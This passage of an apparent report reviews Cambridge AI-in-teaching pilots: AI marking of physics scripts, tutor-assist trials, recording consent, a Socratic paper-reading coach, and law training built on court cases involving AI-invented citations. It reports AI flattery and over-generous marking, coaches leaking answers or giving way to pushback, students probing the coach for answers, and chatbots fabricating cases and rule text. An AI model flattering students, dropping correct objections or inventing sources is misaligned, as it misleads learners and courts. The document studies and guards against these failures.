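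The shortage of extreme marks may carry over, depending on the model. Donaldson and colleagues had newer models mark 54 physics solutions and fitted a line for each model relating its marks to a human's. For human marks of 20% and 90%, the lines predict marks of about 44% and 93% from ChatGPT-5.1, and 21% and 89% from DeepSeek-V3.2. ChatGPT-5.1 was therefore much too generous to bad work and about right for good work, while DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly distorted the marks. Generosity to bad work matters in a supervision even though the marks don't count, because the supervisor most needs to hear about the students with the worst scripts.

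ChatGPT-4o wrote all 54 solutions, and a confused second-year student probably makes different kinds of mistakes. However, the models in the study are about a year old. Among the models that Donaldson and colleagues tested, those better at solving text-based problems also tended to make smaller errors when marking flawed handwritten scripts. Current models should therefore do better, although the comparison covers only a few models.

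The models already gave the same marks when a mistake was clear-cut. In a relativity problem, a student did the first part correctly but left out the step that converts the result from one frame of reference to another. Every model gave 7 out of 13, split the same way between the parts of the question. Cambridge supervisors could perhaps leave omissions like this to the AI fairly soon, and spend their reading time on the muddled attempts.

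### Whether tutors teach better with AI

Finding the difficulties is only useful if the teaching improves. The best evidence on whether it does comes from two randomised trials of AI that helps human tutors teach maths to schoolchildren online.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) is a study of 783 tutors who taught by text chat in a school district in the southern United States. Their 1,013 pupils were mostly from poorer families and had been performing below the expected level. A computer assigned about half the tutors to a version of the platform with an extra button. When a pupil made a mistake, the tutor could press the button to get three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for others or ignore them all, without the pupil ever seeing the tool.

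Each lesson ended with a short test that pupils had to pass before moving on. They passed in 62% of sessions when the tutor didn't have the button and 66% when the tutor did. The effect was larger for tutors the company had given low ratings. Their pupils' pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. The researchers estimate that pupils were 14 percentage points more likely to pass when the tutor used the tool, which implies that tutors used it in only about three sessions out of ten. Tutors with the button more often asked pupils to explain their reasoning and less often offered general encouragement such as "Good job".

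Wang and colleagues originally planned to judge the tool by pupils' end-of-year maths scores. But the trial lasted only about seven weeks, and pupils met different tutors from one session to the next, so most had some lessons with the tool and some without. The researchers switched to using the lesson tests, and found no significant improvement in the end-of-year scores. The trial therefore shows that the tool helped pupils within individual lessons, but not whether they knew more maths by the end of the year.

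The second trial gave the AI a larger role. In 2025, Google and the maths platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). In about half of the chats, the tutor wrote the messages. In the others, LearnLM drafted them, and the tutor could approve, edit or replace each draft before the pupil saw it. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers and used both methods on the same days.

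| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on second attempt | Correct on first question of next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The result for the question on the next topic is the most interesting, because pupils answered it without help. Pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those tutored by humans, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%. That's encouraging, but it comes from a single multiple-choice question shortly after the chat, and the company that makes the model ran the trial.

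The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Their edits rarely corrected the maths. About 44% of the edits changed the pace, usually because LearnLM kept drafting probing questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience, and another 20% changed the tone. A supervisor who works from AI-suggested questions will probably have the same problem, since a student who has understood the point wants to move on.

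The researchers report only five factual errors in all the drafts, but they found these by reviewing the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten. Five is a minimum, because the count leaves out any error that a tutor missed and approved. The trial also doesn't show how often people approve a mistake after fifty good drafts in a row. A Cambridge team could find out by having a second supervisor check a random sample of the flags that the first had approved.

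Neither trial was much like a supervision. LearnLM was given the question, the pupil's wrong answer and a description of the misconception behind it, whereas the Cambridge system will have to work out the misconception from a page of algebra. Both tools also helped during typed conversations, when a tutor has time to read a suggestion. A supervisor facing two students can't do this without ignoring them, so the AI is probably best used beforehand. Weaker tutors benefited more, which is relevant to Cambridge because so many supervisors are early in their careers. But those tutors taught children aged roughly 8 to 12, and a doctoral student in physics may need more help with explaining than with knowing what to explain.

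Some academics worry that supervisors will get worse at this work if AI does it for them. Dave Clements, a physicist at Imperial College London, told the student newspaper Felix that a professor who keeps outsourcing feedback will become less good at giving it (Daka, 2026, *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*). But three of the five LearnLM tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching. They were experienced teachers who could compare the AI's methods with their own, whereas a first-year doctoral student who relies on AI may never develop any. Neither trial tested how tutors managed after the tool was taken away. The Cambridge team could test this by asking supervisors to find the difficulties in one set of scripts at the start of term and another at the end, both times without AI.

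To test whether students benefit, the team could give supervisors the AI's flags for only some problem sheets. If a supervisor covers four sheets in Lent term, a computer could choose which two come with flags. At the end of term, students would answer one new question on each sheet's topic without AI, and the team would compare the same students' answers for sheets with and without flags. Flags for the optics sheet shouldn't much affect how someone teaches the sheet on waves in plasmas, because difficulties with one sheet are mostly specific to its topic.

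### Recording and correcting explanations

The supervisor then chooses how much to record. Recording everything is easiest on the day but makes a lot of work later. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an hour's supervision produces a transcript of around 9,000 words. If the software gets 98% of them right, 180 are wrong. Just reading the transcript takes more than half an hour. A three-minute explanation at the end of the supervision, with the whiteboard in view, produces 450 words and about nine errors, which the supervisor can correct on the spot.

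Mistakes in a physics transcript are also unusually harmful. Losing the word "minus" reverses the answer. "This term cancels with that one" means nothing without the whiteboard, so the system has to match the speech to what is written there. An AI summary can introduce a worse mistake by presenting a student's wrong suggestion as the conclusion. For example, if a student suggests that kinetic energy is conserved when two lumps of clay stick together, and the supervisor asks, "Is it?", the summary may state that it is. The student who reads this in May will trust it because it appears to come from the supervisor.

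Cambridge is already piloting AI note-taking with administrators, who use it to draft committee minutes. In ai@cam's *How AI is helping reduce the burden of committee administration* (2026), Jackie Hall of the Clinical School estimates that the AI is about 80% of the way there and says it still saves time. But experienced staff edit those minutes, and committee members usually know what they decided. Students would find it harder to spot the mistakes left in AI notes, because they revisit an explanation when they are unsure of it.

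Supervisors can also dictate their feedback. Thrishantha Nanayakkara, who teaches design engineering at Imperial, reads a student's report, records about ten minutes of spoken comments and has ChatGPT arrange them under headings such as strengths and areas for improvement. Nanayakkara checks the result before sending it, according to Daka. The academic makes the judgements, and the recording doesn't include any student's voice.

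Finally, the supervisor has to decide when to release the explanation and to whom. If students receive a full solution straight after the supervision, they may read it instead of trying the problem again. The system could hold the explanation back until they have uploaded a second attempt. If the course reuses the sheet next year, students may also see this year's explanations before attempting it. Explaining the underlying idea with a slightly different problem reduces this risk.

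### Consent when the supervisor is asking

The University of Cambridge's *Policy on the Recording of Teaching Materials/Lectures* (2025) covers supervisions as well as lectures. It requires students' consent, verbal or written, to record any session in which they are expected to contribute. In a supervision, everyone present must normally consent, according to the University's *Lecturer Information Sheet* (2025). The policy was due for review in summer 2026, so a team starting now should check the current version.

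Under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a recording of an identifiable student is personal data, and so is a note that a named student doesn't understand torque. A university needs a lawful basis for using such data. Consent is one, but it has to be freely given, and a student can withdraw it at any time. Consent is also harder to rely on when the organisation asking for it has much more power than the person, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. Universities therefore often rely instead on the work being part of their public task, which still lets students object to the use of their data. They often ask for permission as well, because their own rules or research ethics require it.

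A student probably can't freely refuse a supervisor's request to record a supervision, because the supervisor usually reports on them to the Director of Studies. Few supervisors would punish a refusal, but an 18-year-old in the second week of term can't be sure of that. The University's rules accept verbal consent, but asking aloud at the start of the supervision is the worst method because the student has to refuse in front of both the supervisor and a friend. It would be better for someone who doesn't teach the students to ask them privately some days before, with no recording as the default. The supervisor then needs to know only whether a group will be recorded, not who refused.

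In a pair, however, the student who agreed can work out who didn't. And because everyone has to agree, refusals add up quickly. If 20% of students refuse, independently of each other, a system can record 64% of pairs and only 51% of groups of three. The team should plan for this, and has several options when one student in a pair says no:

- The supervisor doesn't record, and both students get written notes.
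- The supervisor records only their own explanation after the students have left.
- The College pairs students who agree with others who agree. This lets more groups use the system, but it advertises who refused and may separate students who work well together.

Recording the explanation afterwards seems the best of these, because the student who agreed loses little and the one who refused has nothing to worry about. When someone in a group has justified concerns, St Mary's University's *Audio recording of lectures and seminars policy* similarly asks the group and staff to consider alternatives, such as sharing another person's handwritten notes with the student who needed the recording.

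Withdrawing consent is awkward for the same reason. If one of two students withdraws, removing that student's voice leaves half a conversation, so it may be best to delete the whole recording. A short explanation without students' voices avoids this problem too.

Students also need to know who can see the material and for how long. A "Cambridge-hosted" system can still send text to an outside company's model, so the team should say whether this one does. Tutor CoPilot removed names before sending messages to an outside model, but Wang and colleagues note that a personal anecdote or an email address can still identify someone. They also limited how much of the conversation they sent, although tutors preferred the suggestions when the model had more of it.

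Because the Colleges are separate legal bodies, the University and each College involved will have to agree who is responsible for the data and who responds if a student asks for a copy. Students have a legal right to ask, so supervisors should assume that students may read the AI's comments about them. The team will probably also need to complete a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks) before it records anyone, and should ideally start it in the autumn, alongside the ethics application.

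The committee pilot is a sensible model for access and storage. Its staff restrict access to recordings, delete them once the minutes are final, and don't use AI to record highly confidential discussions. A supervision tool could likewise let only the students and their supervisor open a recording, and delete the audio once the supervisor has corrected the explanation. The students could keep the explanation until after their exams. Directors of Studies should have no access, since students would otherwise have good reason to treat every supervision as an assessment. If the researchers want to keep recordings for longer to study the system's accuracy, they should ask for that permission separately, so that students can use the tool without having their recordings kept for research.

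### Whether students will still risk being wrong

A supervision works best when students say things they aren't sure about. If a recording makes them keep quiet, the supervisor loses the most direct evidence of what they don't understand, which flags on a script can't fully replace. This matters much less in lectures, where most students never speak. Canterbury Christ Church University's *Digital Learning Capture Policy* (2023) recognises that recording may be inappropriate for small-group discussion, and encourages staff to pause it.

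Recording also has benefits. Cambridge students prefer to be taught in person but value recordings when illness or a timetable clash keeps them away, according to the University of Cambridge's *Guidance on Recording*. They also report that having a recording available makes them less anxious about their work. The guidance is mainly about lectures, but a student who misses a supervision arguably loses more than one who misses a lecture, because supervisions have no printed notes. A recording could also help students who find it hard to follow an argument and write it down at the same time.

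Students mostly want to revisit the supervisor's explanation and would rather nobody kept their wrong answers, so the supervisor can record just the explanation. This loses something, because the most useful explanations often respond to a particular mistake, but the supervisor can still explain why, for example, conservation of energy fails in a problem without saying who tried to use it. Recording the whole discussion means extra correction and a risk that students will stay silent, and it's hard to think of much it would add to a three-minute explanation that would justify either.

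The pilot could test how large that risk is. For groups that have agreed to recording, a computer could choose the weeks in which the supervisor records the whole discussion. After each supervision, the supervisor would note roughly how many times a student offered an answer they weren't sure of. The count would be crude, and the supervisor would know which weeks were recorded, but it would still show a large fall, such as from ten tentative answers to four.

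The system can also log how often students open the explanations. If only five of 40 students with access have opened any by the Easter vacation, the team could drop the recording and spend its remaining time on the flags.

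## Using an AI coach to teach the reading of scientific papers

Matthew Weatherhead's project in the Department of Psychology starts from the concern that students who rely on AI summaries of papers may not develop their own analytical skills. According to ai@cam, the coach will instead ask students about a paper's methods, evidence and interpretation, and encourage them to explain and refine their answers. Students will use the coach directly, whereas in the physics project a supervisor can discard a bad suggestion before any student sees it.

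### What the comparison can show

The control students will do equivalent structured exercises without adaptive AI feedback, so if the students with the coach do better, extra practice can't explain the difference. Suppose both groups read a study that links short sleep to anxiety and are asked what else could explain the link. The coach bases its next question on each student's answer, while students in the control group all get the same next question whatever they wrote.

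The effect that the comparison measures depends on what the control students see after they answer. If they see nothing, the coached group differs both in getting feedback and in having it adapted to each student's answer. Giving the control group a model answer after each question would leave adaptivity as the only difference. This is worth doing because a model answer takes almost no effort to provide, and the coach has to work better than that to justify the effort of building it.

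In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested these kinds of feedback separately in an online experiment. They taught 400 American adults to turn word problems about fences into equations. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, and another also saw a standard explanation. A third group got the standard explanation plus an AI's explanation of their mistake. The last group chatted with a Socratic tutor, an AI that asked questions until they found the equation themselves.

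On a test taken immediately afterwards, students given personalised explanations did no better than those given standard ones, and neither group did reliably better than students who were only shown the answer. The Socratic group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two explanation groups on harder versions of the practice problems (effect size 0.24). So a coach that only comments on each answer may add little to a printed model answer, but one that makes the student try again may help.

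However, the Socratic sessions averaged 13.3 minutes and the explanation sessions about 7. The explanation groups could have done nearly twice as many problems given the same time as the Socratic groups, and might have caught up. Weatherhead's team could avoid this uncertainty by giving both groups the same hours, with extra exercises for control students who finish early.

Even if run perfectly, this trial can't show that the coach is better than ordinary teaching, because neither group gets ordinary teaching on the same papers. It also can't show that the coach is better than free use of a chatbot, which many students would probably choose. A third group would allow one of these comparisons, but with 60 students it would raise the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect from about 0.73 to about 0.89 standard deviations. Two groups is the right choice for a pilot, as long as nobody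 reports a positive result as proof that AI coaching is better than supervisions.

### How to build the coach

A coach of this kind can be an ordinary language model with long instructions. The model needs the full text of the paper, since an abstract often leaves out details that students should question. A teacher's notes on the study's strengths and weaknesses also help, because comparing a student's answer with the notes is easier for the model than finding the flaws by itself. The notes will miss some flaws, so the instructions should allow students to make sound points that aren't in the notes, and the system should mark those conversations for a teacher to read.

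The instructions then set out a sequence of questions. For a paper in psychology, a reasonable order is:

1. What do the researchers claim?
2. What did they measure, and in whom?
3. What else could have produced the same result?
4. How strong a conclusion does the evidence support?
5. What further study would settle the matter?

The early questions check that the student has read the paper, and the later ones require judgement. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*. They built a reading tool at the University of Tokyo and gave its language model 163 examples of "why" and "how well" questions to imitate, because readers can find the answers to "what" and "how" questions in the text. Twelve senior PhD researchers rated the model's questions as more relevant and more critical than those in the older set the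 examples came from, but harder to understand.

The ratings may make the model look better than it is. One of the older questions asked whether a paper's implications were insightful. The model's question about the same section was 23 words long and asked how those implications might inform future technology. This takes the implications for granted, which is close to the opposite of critical reading. A teacher should read the model's questions before students do and shorten most of them.

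The coach also has to choose which weakness to pursue. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes MAIKE, a Socratic chatbot that does this for pupils' argumentative essays. It analyses the essay, generates eight questions about its weaknesses, and uses a separate prompt to pick one. That prompt favours questions that address a real weakness and that the pupil can answer without further research. Pupils never see the analysis, and they revise the essay themselves after discussing an idea. In a classroom study with 65 pupils, those who carried more ideas from the discussion into their revisions tended to improve more. Weatherhead's coach could finish by asking students to rewrite their first judgement of the paper.

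Finally, the coach needs rules for giving hints and for stopping. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, the tutor withheld the answer at first, but stated and explained it if the participant had not found it after six replies. For a paper, the coach could give increasingly specific hints, starting with a narrower question, then the relevant passage, then a similar flaw in a different study, and then the explanation. It should also stop when the student has understood the point.

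Deciding when to stop coaching is harder for a paper than for an equation, which software can check. A workable rule is to stop once the student has named a specific alternative explanation and said how it would produce the result. "There could be confounding variables" should not be enough, because students can learn to write that about any study.

Locking the coach until students have read the paper may reduce its benefit, so a lock is worth testing before it is imposed. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested a similar lock with 334 university students, who had 25 minutes to study an economics text. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than those with only the text. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor did not score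 detectably higher than the text-only group. However, the difference between the two AI groups was not quite significant, and answering multiple-choice questions on a textbook is very different from judging a paper.

### A good question, a leading question and a wrong correction

Suppose a paper reports a survey of 2,000 students carried out in a single week. Students who slept less than six hours a night scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire, and the paper concludes that universities could reduce anxiety by helping students sleep more. The coach asks whether the evidence supports this. A student writes, "Yes, because the sample is large and the result is highly significant."

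A good reply would be: "A large sample makes it unlikely that the link is a fluke. What are the different ways the link could have come about?" This accepts what is right in the answer and leaves the student to think of the alternatives. If the student is stuck, the coach could hint: "Suppose sleep has no effect on anxiety. How could this survey still have found a link?"

A leading question would be "Isn't it possible that anxiety is keeping these students awake?" The student can type "yes" without doing any of the reasoning. The conversation would still look like a success in the logs, because it contains the right idea and the student agreed with it.

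Now suppose the student answers well, pointing out that anxiety could cause poor sleep or that a heavy workload could cause both. They add that measuring sleep in October and anxiety in December would help but not settle the question. The coach replies, "Not quite. If the researchers measure sleep first, anxiety can't be the cause, so the study would show that poor sleep leads to anxiety."

This correction is wrong. A student's anxiety in October may have caused the bad sleep and lasted until December, and the workload could still explain both. But the correction sounds like a methods textbook, so a second-year student might well abandon a correct answer. Only someone who knows research methods would spot the mistake in a transcript, so the team can't leave the checking to a technician.

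### What trials of AI tutors have found

The best-known university trial, published in 2025, is by Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard. In autumn 2023, fewer than 200 physics students took one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor, and half had the AI lesson first. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports average scores after the lesson of 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class. Compared with what they knew beforehand, students gained more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and they spent less time on the lesson.

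This is impressive because the class was a good one, in which students worked on problems together and got feedback. The Hechinger Report explains that Kestin gave the AI tutor the same activities and feedback notes he had prepared for the class, so the model didn't have to work out the physics itself. The trial shows that a carefully prepared tutor can teach a topic quickly. But it covered only two lessons, with a test straight after each, so it provides little evidence about whether students would keep using one for a term or remember more at the end of it.

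An economics trial lasted longer but was less precise. *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason*, by Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya, describes Macro Buddy, a chatbot for a macroeconomics course at the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse. They gave it the course's lecture transcripts, slides and homework questions, turned off its web access, and instructed it to ask guiding questions. If a student asked why lower prices might increase spending, it would ask what happens to people's purchasing power when prices fall.

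The course had 140 students in four sections. After the first exam, the researchers randomly chose which section would study alone, in groups, alone with Macro Buddy, or in groups with Macro Buddy. Average scores fell in every section on the second exam. On the third, the section that studied in groups with Macro Buddy did best, and the section that used Macro Buddy alone did better than the one that studied alone without it. Students took all the exams in person and without AI, which is a strength of the study. But each method had only one section of about 35 students, so other differences between the sections could easily explain the results. The article ranks the sections but gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether the differences were large.

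Larger trials in 2026 have been fairly encouraging. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students before and after an hour of tutoring, using questions modelled on the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than no tutoring, and by about as much as human tutoring. But the students without tutoring watched videos unrelated to the exam, so the trial doesn't show whether AI tutoring is better than an hour of well-designed exercises, as Weatherhead's coach has to be.

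The trial most like ai@cam's programme is Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The researchers gave technical support to instructors, who designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. They randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later. Across 7,200 students, the tools raised scores on exams without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors in 19 classes built coaches that used Socratic questioning, but most combined several tools, and the trial was too small to show which tools helped. The trial still supports ai@cam's decision to back people who know their own courses.

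Other trials found little or no benefit. In *Interact More, Learn More?*, a randomised trial presented in April 2026, students in an introductory marketing course had an AI tutor that drew on a store of documents. They did no better than students with conventional teaching, and were no more interested in the course or confident about it. Asher and colleagues also summarise a two-year trial in 18 middle schools, in which Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, a tutor that withholds answers. Khanmigo raised test scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what pupils gain from the same company's exercises without generative AI.

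The most worrying result for the Cambridge project is that the Socratic group in Asher and colleagues' experiment did better only on the kinds of problem they had practised. They did no better than the other participants on a question about a different kind of fence or one that combined several difficulties. A psychology student who practises on a survey about sleep needs to be able to judge a brain-imaging study later, which differs from the survey much more than one fence problem differs from another.

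Fang and colleagues' study is the closest to what Weatherhead plans, and its results are more hopeful. They randomly assigned 46 students to three groups, which all read six short papers over two weeks and answered questions on them. Two groups got feedback from one or more AI agents, while the third saw a fixed reminder to improve their answers. On a new paper afterwards, the AI groups' critical thinking scores had risen by more than a standard deviation, while the third group's had not risen significantly. These gains are relative to the students' own earlier scores, so they aren't comparable with the 0.24 above. The fixed reminder also contained no feedback on the paper, so a printed model answer might have produced much of the same benefit.

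### Testing students on an unfamiliar paper

In the final test, each student should read a new paper alone, without AI, and write an evaluation of it, because this is the skill the project is meant to improve. Fang and colleagues gave students 90 minutes for this. They used one paper before the training and another afterwards, and swapped the two for half of the students so that an easier second paper couldn't be mistaken for progress. A Cambridge team could use the same design.

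Their test gave students a question about each section of the paper, much like the questions in the training. A student could become good at answering such questions and still never think of asking them. Since Weatherhead wants students to evaluate research independently, the test should begin with an open question, such as "How far should we believe this paper's main conclusion, and why?" Specific questions can follow on a separate sheet once students have handed in their first answer. If the coach group does better only on the second sheet, its students still depend on someone else to ask the questions.

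The test should also include a sound paper. Students who practise finding flaws may start to find them everywhere, and complaining about the sample size is an easy way to sound critical. If every test paper has a serious flaw, a student who distrusts everything will score well. If the test includes one flawed paper and one sound one, markers can give credit for trusting the right one.

Before the test, two lecturers should separately list the points that a good evaluation would make, then agree on how much each is worth. Someone then removes the names, mixes the scripts from both groups, and gives them to markers who did not teach the students. Students in the coach group should not mention the coach in their answers, or the markers will know which group they were in.

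Marking evaluations is much less consistent than marking equations. Two members of Asher and colleagues' team scored the equations separately and agreed 98% of the time. Fang and colleagues used four markers for each answer, and the reliability of the average mark was about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This implies a reliability of only about 0.5 for a single marker. Lower reliability makes a real effect harder to detect, so a trial looking for a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations would need about 80 students per group with four markers and about 128 with one. Adding markers is probably easier than recruiting another 48 psychology students for each of two groups.

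### How the coach can fail

Some students will try to get the answers out of the coach. They may say they have already tried, ask for an example that happens to be the paper in front of them, or type "don't know" until the rules allow an explanation. A limit of six replies, like Asher and colleagues', works well for students who are trying, but the others then know how long to wait. The coach could count only replies that contain an attempt. Sometimes the coach gives answers away without being pressed. One instructor in Li and colleagues' trial rewrote the instructions several times, but the chatbot still answered the discussion questions.

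The team can reduce this by having a second model check each reply against the teacher's notes and block any that reveals a flaw the student hasn't yet found. A few students could also spend an afternoon before the trial trying to break the coach. Students can still paste the coach's questions into another chatbot, so a good conversation doesn't show that a student can evaluate a paper.

The coach may also praise weak reasoning. In a sample conversation from Asher and colleagues' experiment, a participant wrote the wrong equation, and the tutor replied that they were off to a great start by using the variables x and y, which the problem had told them to use. This is harmless when the next question exposes the mistake, as it did there. It is worse in a discussion of a paper, where a student who reads "great point" after a vague answer may reasonably think the answer was good.

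Models can also give up a correct objection when a student pushes back. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, wrote 360 sets of test conversations in which a simulated student defends a misconception with misplaced jargon, an appeal to their notes, or a plea not to be told they are wrong. GPT-5.2 gave way more often to the appeals and pleas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was especially vulnerable to the jargon. Newer models may well be firmer, but the team could easily check the one it uses by writing 60 weak answers about its own papers, replying to each correction with something like "my supervisor said a large sample fixes this", and counting how often the coach backs down. If the coach never does, the true rate for such cases is probably below 5%.

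The most likely failure is that students stop using the coach. Temple University (2026) describes a study by Joshua Mask of 32 honours students in macroeconomics, whose homework platform included an AI tutor. They took it up quickly but used it much less as the semester went on. Students who used more hints made more attempts at each question and did not get higher scores. Struggling students probably ask for more hints, though, so this doesn't show that the hints were useless.

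In the Khanmigo trial, pupils used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Asher and colleagues think this is because such tutors wait for students to ask for help, whereas theirs started a conversation after every attempt. Their participants found the Socratic sessions less frustrating than the explanations, even though the Socratic sessions took nearly twice as long. But these participants were paid to finish a single session, and a Cambridge student with an essay due may be more frustrated by a coach that answers every question with another.

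Weatherhead's team could schedule the sessions in class, or have supervisors discuss the same paper a few days later, so that students have a reason to finish. Both groups should get the same arrangement. The team should also test the students who give up on the coach, and count them in the coach group.

A study elsewhere in Cambridge suggests a way to measure persistence. *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes an experiment with 150 sixth-form students, who could attempt up to eight maths problems that were meant to be too hard for them. A computer assigned each student to a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo or the open internet. Ennion, a doctoral student in the Faculty of Education, recorded how many problems each student attempted, whether they went on to the second set, and how difficult they wanted future problems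 to be. The analysis had just begun in August 2025. The psychology team could do something similar by offering both groups an optional extra paper after the final test and counting how many students choose to evaluate it.

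## Teaching law students to check AI-generated research

In Antoinette Nestor's law project, "Seeing How We Think", students in mock supervisions will get AI-generated legal research that looks plausible but may be unreliable or may cite invented sources. They will check it against the original authorities (the judgments and statutes it cites) and answer questions that challenge their conclusions. The resulting toolkit is for law supervisors, but ai@cam thinks the lessons could be useful in other subjects too.

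### Three ways to get a case wrong

AI-generated research can go wrong in at least three ways when it cites a case:

- The case doesn't exist, which makes it a fabricated citation.
- The case exists, but the AI describes it wrongly, for example by making up a quotation or reversing the result.
- The case exists and the description is accurate, but the case doesn't support the argument.

A beginner can catch a fabricated citation without understanding any law, because a search in the right database finds nothing. When the AI has misdescribed a real case, the search succeeds, and the student has to read the judgment to find the mistake. This is difficult because judges often set out arguments they later reject. For example, the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) records an argument that a barrister's conduct did not meet the threshold for contempt proceedings, but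 eight paragraphs later the court decides that it did. A student who searched for "threshold" and stopped at the first passage would believe the opposite of what the court decided.

An accurate description of an irrelevant case is probably the hardest error to notice, because everything the AI wrote about the case is true. The same barrister later said they had meant to cite a real case, *Kelly v Birmingham*, but accepted that it concerned section 188(1) of the Housing Act 1996, while their argument was about section 188(3). Both subsections deal with temporary housing for homeless people, but section 188(1) requires a council to provide it while first looking into some applications, and section 188(3) only allows a council to provide it while reviewing its decision. Someone new to housing law could read *Kelly* carefully and still miss the problem.

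A lawyer has to avoid all three errors. In a 2025 family case, a judge said that anyone who cites cases, whether or not they have a lawyer, must ensure that the cases "are genuine and provide authority for the proposition advanced", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use*.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The High Court's judgment of June 2025 deals with two cases. In the first, a man called Ayinde challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed its decision on his application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that don't exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the citation number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that section 188(3) "requires" a council to provide accommodation, when the section says "may".

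The council's solicitor said they couldn't find the cases and was told these were "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed the barrister to pay £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI for legal research but later said they might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in search results. The High Court never established where the cases came from.

In the second case, Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from a Qatari bank and a related company. He and his solicitor put 45 citations before the court. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to the judge dealing with the application. Many of the other 27 did not contain the quotations attributed to them, did not support the argument or had nothing to do with the subject. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it.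 If the solicitor had checked only whether the cases existed, they would have found the 18 invented ones but missed many other errors.

The High Court warned that freely available chatbots can't do reliable legal research, and that lawyers must check a chatbot's output against an authoritative source before using it. Those who don't "risk severe sanction", which can range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings, or a police investigation if a lawyer deliberately deceives the court. In these two cases the court referred the barrister and both solicitors to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings.

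The High Court also disagreed with a tax tribunal's suggestion to ask the AI not to answer when it is unsure and to explain the weaknesses of the argument. The court did not think this materially reduces the risk, though students may well have heard the same advice.

### Newer English cases

The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) would make good teaching material because the AI told the user to check its answer. In March 2026, a judge asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI, which made up the text of a real rule, 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules. It also recommended several times that the solicitor check the wording on the government's legislation website, but the solicitor doesn't seem to have done so.

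Two lawyers, both more senior than the junior, then missed the error. One had looked for such a power before and found none, but assumed that the junior had found something new. The other, a partner with more than 25 years' experience, took the quotation at face value. Neither knew that the junior had used AI. When the judge queried the quotation, the junior used AI for the reply as well, and the firm told the court that the words had only been a summary.

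The Law Gazette reports that the judge publicly admonished the firm and the senior lawyers, and said the junior seemed to have "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process". SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* says the judge attributed the junior's letters to a serious lack of care and judgement rather than dishonesty.

Public prosecutors have made similar mistakes. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a Crown Prosecution Service record that referred three times to a case called *R v J*, which doesn't exist. The prosecutor said they had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The court did not explain how the error arose, so AI may not have been involved, but the service had admitted in July to putting AI-invented cases before the High Court.

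The judges decided that *R v J* made no difference to the outcome, because they rejected the criticisms of the legal principles attributed to it. Law students can easily miss that an argument citing an invented case needs another authority but may still be right. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), for example, one of two invented cases was supposed to show that courts should generally allow changes to a claim before trial if the changes make it clearer and don't harm the other side. This sounds like sensible law, so a reader has little reason to look up the case.

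The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Lee (2026), a barrister, has collected 100 confirmed or suspected incidents across the UK in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee provisionally attributes 64% to people or companies representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lawyers will therefore often have to check an opponent's citations, as the council's solicitor did in *Ayinde*.

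### How to check a case

Students should check each case in this order:

1. Find the judgment in an official source, such as the National Archives' database or the official Law Reports. A web search isn't enough, because a search for *El Gendi* can now turn up reports of the *Ayinde* judgment. Asking the chatbot again is worse. In *Mata v Avianca*, an American case from 2023, the court ordered a lawyer to produce seven cases that nobody could find, and the lawyer had ChatGPT summarise them.
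2. Match the names, the court and the citation. The citation that the barrister gave for *El Gendi*, [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), means judgment 2435 of 2020 in the Administrative Court, part of the High Court of England and Wales. It leads to a genuine judgment, so a student who looked only at the number could accept the case.
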